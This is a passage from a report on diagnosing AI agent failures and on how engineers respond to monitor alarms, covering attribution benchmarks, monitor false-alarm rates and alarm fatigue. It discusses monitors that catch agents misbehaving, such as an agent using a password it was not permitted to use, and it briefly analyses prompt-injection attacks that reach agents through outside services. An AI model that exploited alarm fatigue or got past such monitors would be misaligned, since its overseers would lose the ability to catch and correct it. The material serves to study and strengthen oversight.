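### What a replay has to reproduce

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody should attribute a failure to something in an agent's history without a test of this kind, because a reader can't tell from a finished transcript whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. They would also require researchers to measure whether the restored copy behaves like the original run.

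Their own experiment gives a reason. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state several times, using a fixed script in place of the model. The restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined which tool calls would fail. When the researchers saved and restored that position too, every difference disappeared.

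Getting the same result from repeated replays doesn't show that they match the original run. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, the mismatch never changed whether the task finally succeeded, and they did not measure how much such mismatches affect a real model. Exact replay may also be impossible with a provider-hosted model, in which case an engineer would have to compare the success rates of repeated runs.

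A replay can also mislead if the engineer corrects the agent's notes but not the payment records. If the engineer changes "181" to "118" in the notes after the €350 has gone out, the agent continues with a history that no longer matches the customer's account, and its behaviour is then weak evidence about the original failure. The replay has to restore the payment records to the same moment as the notes.

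### How accurately software finds the step

Replays take time and need an environment that can be restored, so most automatic tools only read the trace. In 2025, they did poorly on Who&When, the first large benchmark for this task, which contained 184 failed runs that people had annotated. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases, and the best score for identifying the exact step was 14.2%.

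Those figures are now out of date. On the same 184 runs, Deng and colleagues used the model GLM-5.2 to identify the responsible agent in 72.3% of cases and the exact step in 52.7%. Their method first maps which earlier steps each step drew information from. It then marks suspicious steps, traces their effects through the map, and asks the model which correction would have made the run succeed. With the same model, the strongest competing method found the exact step in 43.5% of cases.

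The newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, is far larger. It contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point, then injecting one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark includes only errors that turned success into failure, so the responsible step is known. On 300 of the text runs, a tool tested by Deng and colleagues identified the exact step in 80.3% of cases but the type of error in only 41.0%. An engineer using such a tool would often learn which step was responsible but still have to work out what went wrong there.

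Most of the jump from about 50% to 80% seems to come from the benchmark. When Deng and colleagues just showed GLM-5.2 the whole run and asked for the faulty step, it identified the step correctly in 17.9% of Who&When runs and 69.7% of the newer runs. A single error inserted into an otherwise successful run is apparently easier to spot than the cause of an ordinary failure. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

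*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that some of these errors can be detected from the text of a single step. Two of the eight text-based agent systems in the benchmark record the agent's reasoning. In those two, a simple word-counting classifier that examined each step separately identified the faulty one in 95% to 100% of runs. In one of them, the reasoning also stopped right after the injected error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning identified the faulty step 99.7% of the time.

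Models that Xu and Gao trained on this system's labels scored almost 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points. Models without that training lost at most 9 points, which is somewhat reassuring for methods such as DeFA that use general-purpose models. But GPT-4.1, one of those models, scored only 58.8% before the reasoning was added.

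The audit also compared injected errors with natural ones in a second benchmark, AFTraj. The word-counting classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Operators deal with natural failures, so they could choose the wrong product if they rely on a vendor's accuracy figure based on injected errors.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports lower scores for AgentScope, a tool that converts the trace into a graph and runs a separate check for each of ten types of failure. The tool was tested on 303 runs of web and coding agents with injected errors. It found the exact step in 28% to 35% of the runs, depending on the model, and came within three steps in roughly half of them with GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. It identified the type of failure in 42% to 46% of the runs, but a run counted as correct if any of the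 types it proposed was right.

| Method | Test | Failed runs | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method in 2025 | Who&When | 184 | 14.2% |
| DeFA | Who&When | 184 | 52.7% |
| DeFA | Who&When Pro, text sample | 300 | 80.3% |
| AgentScope | Its developers' own set | 303 | 28–35% |

Some of the misses in these tests come from different definitions of the mistake to be found. Who&When generally marks the first mistake, whereas AgentScope looks for the one that best explains the outcome. Bi and colleagues found that many of AgentScope's "wrong" answers with GPT-5.1 were later steps in the same chain of events. In the lamp trace, that would be like answering step 5 when the label is step 3, and an engineer who started at step 5 would probably still find the mix-up.

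### Diagnoses scored by whether they work

Scoring by replay avoids that argument. Canale and Soulis gave 13 models the full traces of 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, and let each model replace one action. Grok 4.7 scored highest on causal repair, with 51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, with 32.3. The ranking means little, because no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for the 78 comparisons. In five of the 62 runs, no model repaired the failure.

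The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, keeping only failures that the agent repeated and rarely recovered from by itself. The agents were small models working in a simulated shop, so their mistakes may be easier or harder to repair than those of a larger agent in a real shop.

Agreement with other models was a poor guide to whether a diagnosis would help. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as the majority of the other models on 87% of the runs, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth for repair. Diagnoses also changed when repeated. When GPT-6 Luna was given the same failures a second time, it chose the same step in only 74% of them.

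In the run with the faulty email, one diagnosis that narrowly missed the fault led to worse results than leaving the agent alone. Nine models chose to replace the email, and seven of those corrections worked in all five continuations. Three models went back to an earlier step and had the agent look up another order, which worked in one to three of the five continuations. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of the refund just before the email, and none of its five continuations succeeded. When the agent repeated its own original refund at that point, it succeeded in three of five.

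### How well people do

People who annotate failures agree fairly well when the cases are clean. In Wang and colleagues' study, two experienced developers independently marked the earliest decisive error in 102 failed coding runs. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had started with 500 runs and discarded those with ambiguous instructions, unfair tests or more than one failed test, so an operator's usual cases would probably produce more disagreement.

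For a random 30 of the 102 runs, the annotators then corrected the step they had marked and let the agent continue. All 30 runs succeeded. The study describes no control in which agents continued from the original step, so some might have recovered anyway, but luck alone is unlikely to explain all 30 successes.

Annotators agree more easily on broader questions. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators sorted failures on a software engineering benchmark by cause, including defects in the task itself, and reached a kappa of 0.929. *CatchBench* (2026) cites another project in which annotators labelled 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect and agreed 89.1% of the time. That leaves about one label in nine in dispute, and the labels don't show which incorrect steps mattered. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as legitimate, and its benchmark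 keeps several experts' answers and reasons instead of requiring a single label.

Annotators can take their time and have a written guide. In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to an operator's task. They gave 12 developers who had built multi-agent systems 20 minutes per case to explain why Magentic-One, a team of agents from Microsoft, had answered a research question wrongly. The developers did one case with an ordinary chronological log and another with the DiLLS tool, which uses a language model to summarise the run at three levels. The top level shows the plan and its revisions, the middle level shows the steps taken for each part of the plan, and the lowest shows the raw log.

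With DiLLS, participants reported an average of 3.67 failures per case, compared with 2.25 using the plain log. Their confidence rose from 3.42 to 4.50 on a five-point scale. They also agreed more often. Three people examined each case under each condition, and 58% of the failures were found by all three with DiLLS, compared with 20% with the log. The extra findings were mostly bad plans and skipped actions, which are hard to see when scrolling through individual messages.

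These results don't show that the participants were right. Sheng and colleagues had no ground truth for a correct diagnosis, so they asked participants to support each finding with evidence. Nobody tested the findings by repairing the system. Someone who reported more failures may have found more real ones or may have listed more harmless oddities. Participants may also have agreed more because they all read the same machine-written summary. If that summary marked a sound step as failed, three people could agree on the same mistake, and their higher confidence would make them less likely to check it.

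One participant concluded from the summaries that the agents were not taking earlier results into account. After revising their plan, the agents found the web address of an article they had already found and again failed to get the information from it, but the system counted this as progress. The participant noticed the contradiction by comparing the agents' assessment of themselves with what each plan had produced.

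Comparing several runs of the same task can also help explain a failure, since an agent may succeed once and fail the next time with identical instructions. For *InconLens*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) met regularly with five developers over six months to learn how they investigate such differences. The developers wanted to compare what information the agent had at the same stage of each run before looking at how it got that information. InconLens therefore lines up runs by milestones, such as extracting a database's structure, even if the agent used a script in one run and read a file in another.

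In the lamp case, this would show that successful runs had "order 118" after step 3 and the failed run had "181". But two runs usually differ in many ways, and the first difference an engineer notices may be harmless. Yan and colleagues describe AGDebugger, a 2025 tool that lets developers reset the conversation to an earlier message and see the resulting branches side by side. Developers can then try a correction quickly, although resetting the conversation does not reverse a payment already made.

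### AI tools for the on-call engineer

Companies now also use language models to investigate incidents across a whole service, with access to logs, graphs and recent changes. These models can read far more than a person woken at night, but Alex Palcuie, an engineer at Anthropic, has said that they tend to mistake correlation for causation.

Suppose a shop starts a sale at 9:00, just as the password for its payment service expires. Traffic doubles and refund jobs begin to fail. An AI tool detects that traffic and failures rose in the same minute and recommends adding servers, but more servers would only start more agents with the same expired password. An engineer could tell whether the password or the traffic was the cause by checking whether jobs fail only at the payment call or requests are timing out everywhere, which takes less time than adding servers.

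A high percentage can mislead in the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp analysed a benchmark of attacks on agents and found that 84.9% of the successful attacks had reached the agent through replies from outside services. But 84.6% of the test tasks they could classify used that route. After adjustment, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high as for attacks through local files, with an uncertainty range from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data could not show that either route was more dangerous. A tool that reported only the 84.9% figure might still prompt an engineer to lock down the outside services.

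Letting the tool run its own tests should help, since it can then check its explanation. *Verifying the Verifiers* gave AI judges different levels of access to failed software tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex with a sandbox for running code did best, agreeing with the human labels at a kappa of 0.833, not far below the 0.929 between people. Other models gained less from the same access. Weaker ones also tended to blame defects in the task for the agent's own failures. An operator who followed their diagnoses would rewrite the instructions without fixing the agent.

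A tool that explains failures well afterwards may be worse at preventing them. Canale and Soulis had five models watch runs live and let them replace one action before it became irreversible. The models weren't told which runs would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it diagnosed the failed runs afterwards, but 30.6 when it watched the same runs live. It tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The three other models that did both tasks showed no clear difference, so the drop may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

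Such tools are slow, which limits their use in an emergency. AgentScope needed about 25 seconds for a four-step trace but about 12.5 minutes for a 120-step one. That delay hardly matters when a team is improving an agent between releases, and an occasional wrong diagnosis matters less then. When Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into a system that rewrites an agent's working instructions, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the same system without the diagnoses.

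A wrong diagnosis by an on-call engineer can lead to a duplicate payment, and people tend to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. Before acting, the engineer can ask the tool which log entry or record would contradict its explanation, and look that up. In the 9:00 incident, the engineer would look for successful payments after traffic doubled. If there were several, the expired password could not be the whole explanation. Adding servers would be the wrong thing to try if no payments had succeeded while other requests were still getting through normally.

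## How people respond to alarms and requests for help

An on-call engineer often starts looking for a fault because a monitor has raised an alarm or an agent has stopped to ask a question. Many of these interruptions are unnecessary, and after handling a lot of them, people respond differently to the next one. Most experiments on this used students or pilots with simulated machinery, so they show how people respond to alarms in general rather than how engineers respond to alarms about AI agents.

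### Why an accurate monitor is usually wrong

Suppose that agents complete 100,000 runs and misbehave in 1 of every 1,000, for instance by using a password they had no permission to use. A monitor catches 95% of the misbehaving runs and wrongly flags 2% of the normal ones. It therefore flags 95 of the 100 misbehaving runs, along with 1,998 of the 99,900 normal ones. The monitor's positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its alarms that are real:

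$$\text{PPV} = \frac{95}{95 + 1{,}998} \approx 4.5\%$$

An engineer would have to investigate about 22 alarms to find one misbehaving agent.

This is Bayes' rule again. If $p$ is the share of runs that misbehave, $h$ the share of those that the monitor catches, and $f$ the share of normal runs that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{hp}{hp + f(1-p)}$$

The table shows what happens when one number changes and the others stay the same.

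| Change | Real alarms | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| The monitor catches all misbehaviour | 100 | 1,998 | 4.8% |
| The monitor catches only half of it | 50 | 1,998 | 2.4% |
| It wrongly flags 1% of normal runs | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% of normal runs | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1 run in 100 misbehaves | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 1 run in 10,000 misbehaves | 9.5 | 2,000 | 0.5% |

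Halving the false alarms almost doubles the PPV, while catching the last few misbehaving runs hardly changes it because there are so few of them. The last row shows that if developers make an agent ten times less likely to misbehave, an alarm from the same monitor becomes about ten times less likely to be correct.

This problem is easy to miss in testing. On a test set with equal numbers of normal and misbehaving runs, 98% of this monitor's alarms would be right. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often have a low PPV in use. The false alarm rate can also change after the test. The monitor that Dubey moved from one model to another flagged 75% of healthy runs. At that rate, only about one alarm in 790 would be real in this example.

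The monitor is far more reliable when it doesn't flag a run than when it does. Only 5 of the 97,907 unflagged runs misbehaved, or about 1 in 20,000. An alarm raises the probability of misbehaviour from 0.1% to 4.5%, which is a reason to look at the run, but not to conclude that the agent misbehaved. If a second monitor with the same error rates also flagged the run, the probability would rise to 69%, provided the two monitors' errors were independent. Two monitors built on the same model may well wrongly flag the same harmless run, in which case the second alarm would add little evidence.

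### The cry-wolf effect

People who receive many false alarms tend to respond more slowly to later alarms or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, for example answering roughly three quarters of the alarms when 75% were true. The rest answered either all of the alarms or none.

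Probability matching produces more mistakes than a fixed rule of answering every alarm when most are true and ignoring every alarm when most are false. When 75% of alarms are true, someone who answers a random three quarters of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, while someone who answers all of them is right 75% of the time. When only 25% are true, matching is again right 62.5% of the time, and ignoring every alarm is right 75% of the time. This comparison counts every mistake as equally bad, though, and few engineers would accept ignoring every alarm about misbehaving agents.

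A later experiment only partly reproduced the result. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students order chemicals for a simulated plant while an alarm system checked the quality of the plant's products. The system caught 80% of the bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers changed only how common bad containers were, which moved the PPV from 10% to 90%. By the formula above, bad containers made up about 5% of the total at the lowest PPV and 82% at the highest. The students could not check whether an alarm was true.

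By the second half of the experiment, students for whom 10% of alarms were true answered about 16% of them, and those for whom 70% or 90% were true answered nearly all. Of the 56 students, 35 responded to at least 90% of the alarms or ignored at least 90%, so most individuals weren't probability matching, even though the averages looked like it. In the groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 of the 35 students ignored nearly all of them.

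The disagreement may arise because some participants could check the alarms and others could not. Manzey and colleagues cite a later review in which Bliss examined his own studies and found all-or-none responses in at most 12% of participants who could check and in up to 52% of those who could not. Averages are therefore a poor guide to what a team is doing. If a team's engineers investigate half of their alarms overall, each engineer may be investigating half, or some may be investigating all of them and others none.

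The cry-wolf effect shrank dramatically when Manzey and colleagues let students check whether an alarm was valid. This held even when checking took more effort, but students responded differently when they were given an additional task. An engineer who can open an agent's trace is in a similar position, except that reading a trace can take many minutes and several other alarms may be waiting.

Wiczorek and Manzey note in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* that recent research has failed to confirm the usual explanation of the cry-wolf effect, which is that false alarms make people respond less by reducing their trust. A company that asks its engineers whether they trust a monitor may therefore learn little about whether they answer its alarms. It could find that out directly from its logs.

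### Compliance and reliance

Researchers distinguish two ways people depend on an alarm system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means taking no action while it is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed faults should reduce only reliance. An engineer whose monitor often raises false alarms but never misses a fault would then be slow to believe an alarm, but would not worry while the monitor was silent.

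Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that people don't neatly separate compliance from reliance. In their experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of the 80 trials, and the students had to report it as fast as they could. One group had no help, and the others had an automated aid that announced problems with the gauge. Two of the aids were flawed. Each was right in 60% of trials, and the researchers told the students which kind of mistake to expect.

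| Aid | Real alarms | False alarms | Missed problems | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 seconds |

Students with the miss-prone aid reacted to its alarms as fast as those with the perfect aid, and they caught about 95% of the problems it missed. Students who got many false alarms took more than twice as long to respond as students with no aid, apparently because they double-checked the gauge after each alarm. They still accepted about a third of the false alarms.

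The false alarms also reduced reliance. This aid never missed a problem, so its users could have safely ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But even before any alarm, they steered worse than the students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept glancing at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people may come to see the whole aid as error-prone, even when it is silent. Each group had only seven or eight students, so the experiment could detect only large differences. For example, the students whose aid gave false alarms steered worse than those whose aid missed problems, but the difference was not statistically significant.

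Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, reached nearly the opposite practical conclusion. Student pilots did a steering task while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment, the warning system made 10 false alarms and 10 misses. In the other, it used a lower threshold and made 16 false alarms and 4 misses. Pilots complied less with these warnings but steered better, and Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers could justify some extra false alarms to avoid misses.

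The two results may be compatible, because the systems differed in how often their alerts were false. About 28% of the warnings were false in the cockpit experiment with the lower threshold, compared with 44% of the alarms in Dixon and colleagues' experiment. A moderate number of false alarms may be worth accepting to reduce misses, while a large number may cancel that benefit. Both rates were well below the 95% in the monitoring example.

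### How reliable an aid has to be

The well-known estimate that an aid must be about 70% reliable to do more good than harm comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. They scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether people did significantly better or worse with an imperfect aid than with none, then fitted a line relating these scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

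Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, and found the threshold much less certain. They kept nine of the 16 studies and added three more. They dropped the others mostly because they lacked a suitable comparison with unaided work. They also measured how large each effect was, not just whether it was statistically significant. Their estimate of the threshold was 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies had found that an aid made people perform worse, and without those two they could not have estimated a threshold at all. The same research group had run both studies, with similar tasks.

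The 70% figure is especially misleading for rare events, because "reliability" here means the share of all cases the aid gets right, including those where it correctly stays silent. The monitor in the opening example is right in 98% of runs, well above the threshold, yet 95% of its alarms are false. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.9% of runs. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with a tool that predicts when aircraft will come too close together. The tool passed their threshold when they counted its correct silences generously, but failed when they left them out.

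They also looked for a minimum PPV and found no reliable relationship between PPV and performance. In one study they included, people searched images better with an aid even though only 23% of its alarms were true. In another, students on a simulated flight did much worse with an aid even though 56% of its alarms were true. How hard the task is without help and how quickly people can check an alarm presumably matter more than PPV alone.

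People can also make too little use of a good aid. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested people who had to decide whether a signal was present, with help from an aid that gave its answer and a confidence rating. The aid was roughly as accurate as one that catches 93% of signals with a 7% false alarm rate. People combined its advice with their own judgement almost as inefficiently as the worst strategy the researchers modelled, and much less efficiently than pairs of people working together. An engineer who overrules a good monitor on instinct may be making the same mistake.

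### Alarms that show how certain they are

One remedy for false alarms is a likelihood alarm, which has several levels, such as amber for "possible" and red for "probable". An engineer could then respond to red at once and leave amber until they have time.

The experiments disagree about how much likelihood alarms help. Wickens and Colcombe describe a 1988 study by Sorkin and colleagues in which the alarms helped people respond to warnings when their other task was hard, and a 2002 study by St. John and Manes in which the alarms made a visual search more accurate. In their own cockpit experiments, Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a third alarm level. Their first experiment, with 12 student pilots, suggested the reverse of the 1988 result, because the extra level sped up responses when steering was easy and slowed them when it was hard.

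The pilots in that experiment may have had little to gain from the added warning level. Red warnings were real 81% of the time, hardly more than the 78% for warnings in the two-level version. Amber warnings were real 48% of the time, and there was a conflict in 28% of the cases with no warning. The amber level mostly marked cases the system couldn't classify, which the pilots still had to work out for themselves.

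In a monitor for agents, the levels could differ far more. Suppose that of the 2,093 alarms in the opening example, 100 were red and 60 of those were real. The PPV would be 60% for red and under 2% for amber. But the amber alarms would include 35 of the 95 misbehaving runs that the monitor caught, so engineers who learned to ignore amber would miss more than a third of those runs.

### What carries over to agents

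The PPV calculation applies to any monitor if the user knows the real rates. The cry-wolf effect probably applies to agents too, since it has appeared in several laboratories with different tasks, though its size could be quite different. The 70% threshold should not be applied to agents, and it isn't clear whether engineers would respond to alarms in proportion to how often they are true, or respond to all or none of them.

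Students in these experiments got feedback that engineers monitoring agents may not get, which could make the problem worse in practice. After every trial, a green or red flash showed Dixon and colleagues' students whether they had been right. Manzey and colleagues' students heard a buzzer after each mistake in training, and then received the alarm system's true error rates. An engineer who dismisses an alarm about an agent may never find out that it was real. Engineers may believe the monitor is useless if every alarm they checked in a month was false, even if some of the alarms they dismissed were real.

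Participants had seconds to press a button, but an engineer may spend half an hour on a trace and still be unsure, so the laboratory response times are a poor guide to how long an engineer would take. Real problems were also frequent in the experiments, occurring in half of Dixon and colleagues' trials. None of the experiments shows how someone responds when they see only one real problem in a week of false alarms.

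### Alarm floods

The experiments above presented alarms one at a time, but a single fault can set off hundreds at once, as happened at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm disturbed several parts of the plant that morning. A valve then stayed shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel that could not drain. About five hours after the first disturbance, some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

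The UK's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Important warnings were lost among many unimportant ones, and the displays gave no overview of the process. The investigators recommended that operators learn to compare how much material enters a unit with how much leaves it. That check would have exposed the shut valve regardless of what the screen showed. Similarly, the payment service's records can show that a silent agent has already paid.

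Industry guidance now sets limits on alarm rates. EEMUA 191, a British guide, classes fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major disturbance as manageable and more than 100 as excessive. At Milford Haven, the rate was about 250 in ten minutes. For normal operation, the American standard ISA-18.2 lists about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one operator and about two as the most that person can manage. If the agents in the opening example completed 10,000 runs a day, the monitor would raise about 209 alarms, or roughly 1.5 every ten minutes. That is within the limit for refinery operators, but the limit doesn't account for having to read a long trace after each alarm. At five minutes each, reviewing 209 alarms would take more than 17 hours.

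People cope with a flood of alarms by ignoring most of the information. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton describes a 1972 study in which a skilled operator facing seven simultaneous alarms never seemed to use more than four, and often used only one. The operator followed the most probable explanation and checked selected readings. This is efficient when the fault is common, but the operator could easily ignore the alarm that would point to a rare one.

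A steady excess of alarms can do harm even without a sudden flood. Before two Washington Metro trains collided in June 2009, the control system had been producing about 8,000 alarms a week about faulty track circuits, or one every 76 seconds. One of these circuits failed to detect the first train, which had stopped. US investigators concluded that so many alarms would have thoroughly desensitised the dispatchers.

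In an agent system, an expired password could make every refund job raise its own alarm within minutes. The PPV formula doesn't help here because it treats each alarm separately. Five hundred jobs that fail for the same reason provide little more evidence about the cause than five do, but an engineer who sees all those alarms could easily believe that several things had broken at once.

### When the agent asks a question

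An agent's request for help is also a kind of alarm, because it signals that something may be wrong. These requests have a positive predictive value (PPV) too, the share that really needed a person's input, and the person answering can become used to requests that don't matter. Unlike most alarms, a request leaves the decision to the person, and the agent may act on the answer immediately.

In the Austin case of January 2026, a Waymo car had correctly stopped for a school bus before it sent a question to a remote assistant, who gave the wrong answer. NTSB investigators found from video that it was the first vehicle to stop, in clear daylight. Three other cars then drove past the bus, and a fourth passed while the Waymo car was waiting for the answer. When the Waymo car drove on, the car behind it followed. No one was hurt.

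The car was stopped while it waited for an answer, as Texas law required, so the wrong answer did more damage than no answer would have. A remote assistant who sees a stopped car as a problem to clear may not notice that stopping was correct.

The cry-wolf effect is one possible explanation for the assistant's error. If, to use invented figures, the bus had its signals on in only 50 of 1,000 such questions, an assistant who always answered "No" would be right 95% of the time but would miss all 50 cases in which a child could be hurt. The four cars that passed the bus may also have misled the assistant by making it look as though traffic was free to go. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the passing cars prompted the Waymo car to ask, whereas the NTSB gives only the order of events. The public record doesn't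 show how many such questions the assistant had answered before, or what they could see.

The question concerned a known danger. By then, according to Shepardson, Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, and Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but the company refused.

Investigators have not yet determined the cause. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB has since added an incident on 25 March to its investigation. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects such investigations to take 12 to 24 months. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened its separate review of Waymo's software fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents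 It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March, although a car can pass a bus illegally without anyone issuing a ticket.

A count of illegal passes can't separate the software's mistakes from those of the human assistants. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the software defect could make a car slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive past it. The car in Austin did the same thing after a human assistant gave it the wrong answer. To judge whether the fix worked, NHTSA will need to know which cars had requested help and what answers they received.

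### When too many agents ask at once

Requests for help can also arrive faster than people can answer them. During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out. The company said the surge of requests to confirm a crossing created a backlog, which delayed answers and added to the congestion.

A small overload can quickly create a backlog. Suppose 70 assistants, about as many as Waymo later said it had on duty, each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 140. They can keep up with 130 requests a minute, but if 150 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute. After 28 minutes, 280 cars are waiting, and each new request takes two minutes to reach an assistant. From then on, every car that asks for help stands still long enough to count as a "stoppage event" under California's rules. Someone reading the log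 later could blame the driving software for stops caused by a shortage of assistants.

An assistant facing such a queue might also be tempted to answer faster. It isn't known whether any did so in San Francisco, but Manzey and colleagues' experiment with extra tasks gives some reason to expect that workload affects how carefully people check.

### How often users say yes

Coding agents ask for permission before running commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of these prompts. It warned that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

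The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users review prompts carefully. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prompts are for harmful actions. A careful user might reject those 10 and another 60 that are harmless but unwanted, and so approve 93%. A careless user might approve all 10 harmful prompts but reject 70 harmless ones because they arrived at an inconvenient moment, and would also approve 93%.

Permission prompts differ from the alarms in most experiments because the prompt itself contains part of the evidence. A user who reads a command to delete a folder can judge it in a few seconds. A command that runs a script is harder to judge, because the script's name may not show what it does and few users will open the file every time.

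To find out whether users are paying attention, a company would have to measure how often they approve requests they should reject. Airport X-ray machines test baggage screeners by occasionally inserting an image of a weapon into a picture of an ordinary bag, recording whether the screener spots it, and then revealing that it was a test. A coding agent's harness could test users the same way, using a dangerous-looking command that it would never run. Telling users the result immediately would also give them feedback that real permission prompts rarely provide.

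## Why a first diagnosis persists

An engineer who takes an alarm seriously still has to work out what caused it, and people often stick with the first explanation they think of. The best evidence comes from cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where recordings show what crews saw and did. People who supervise AI agents usually have more time and face less danger, so the error rates below may not apply to them.

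### Recognising a familiar pattern

Experienced operators usually recognise a pattern and respond in the way that has worked before, searching systematically for the cause only if that fails. *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response* (Sallee and Gibbons, 1998) draws on the psychologist James Reason to describe three kinds of behaviour behind this. In skill-based behaviour, a person carries out a familiar task almost automatically. In rule-based behaviour, they apply a remembered rule, such as "if there is a loud bang, an engine has failed". In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so they reason from what they know about the system. As people gain experience, they do more of their work automatically.

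An engineer who has restarted dozens of crashed refund jobs may restart a silent one without considering any other cause. This saves time when the usual cause is the real one, and some emergencies leave no time for anything else. Flight recordings of aborted take-offs show that pilots often decided and acted within two seconds of the fault. But when two faults produce the same pattern, an operator whose rule has always worked has no reason to hesitate before applying it.

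### Fixation, confirmation bias and automation bias

Suppose an engineer establishes that a refund job crashed, then assumes that no money has gone out. In the running example, 8 of the 15 crashed jobs had not yet paid, so the chance that this assumption is correct is 53%.

Fixation means clinging to a diagnosis despite new evidence. For example, if the customer later writes to thank the shop for the money, a fixated engineer assumes the message is about another order.

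Confirmation bias means looking mainly for evidence that fits the diagnosis, or giving such evidence too much weight. The engineer searches the agent's log for error messages, finds three and feels surer. But both kinds of crash leave error messages, so they say nothing about the payment. Bayes' rule, written for two competing causes A and B and a piece of evidence E, shows why:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

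The last fraction is 1 when both causes are equally likely to produce the evidence. The odds then stay at 8 to 7, however many error messages the engineer finds. Only the payment service's records would settle the question.

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of checking it. Suppose the dashboard labels the job "not paid" because the harness never received a confirmation. An engineer who accepts the label is treating the missing confirmation as proof that no payment was made. The same bias can lead an operator to do nothing because no alarm has sounded.

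All three can lead to the same duplicate payment. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know what the engineer looked at, and in what order, before clicking "restart".

### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was cooled by water under high pressure. A tank called the pressuriser kept the pressure up, and a relief valve on top of it opened if the pressure rose too far. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps elsewhere in the plant stopped. The reactor's pressure rose, the relief valve opened and the reactor shut itself down, all as designed. The valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping.

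A light in the control room went off when the plant cut the power that had opened the valve. The unlit light showed only that the valve had received the command to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. An engineer makes the same mistake by reading "request accepted" from a payment tool as proof of payment.

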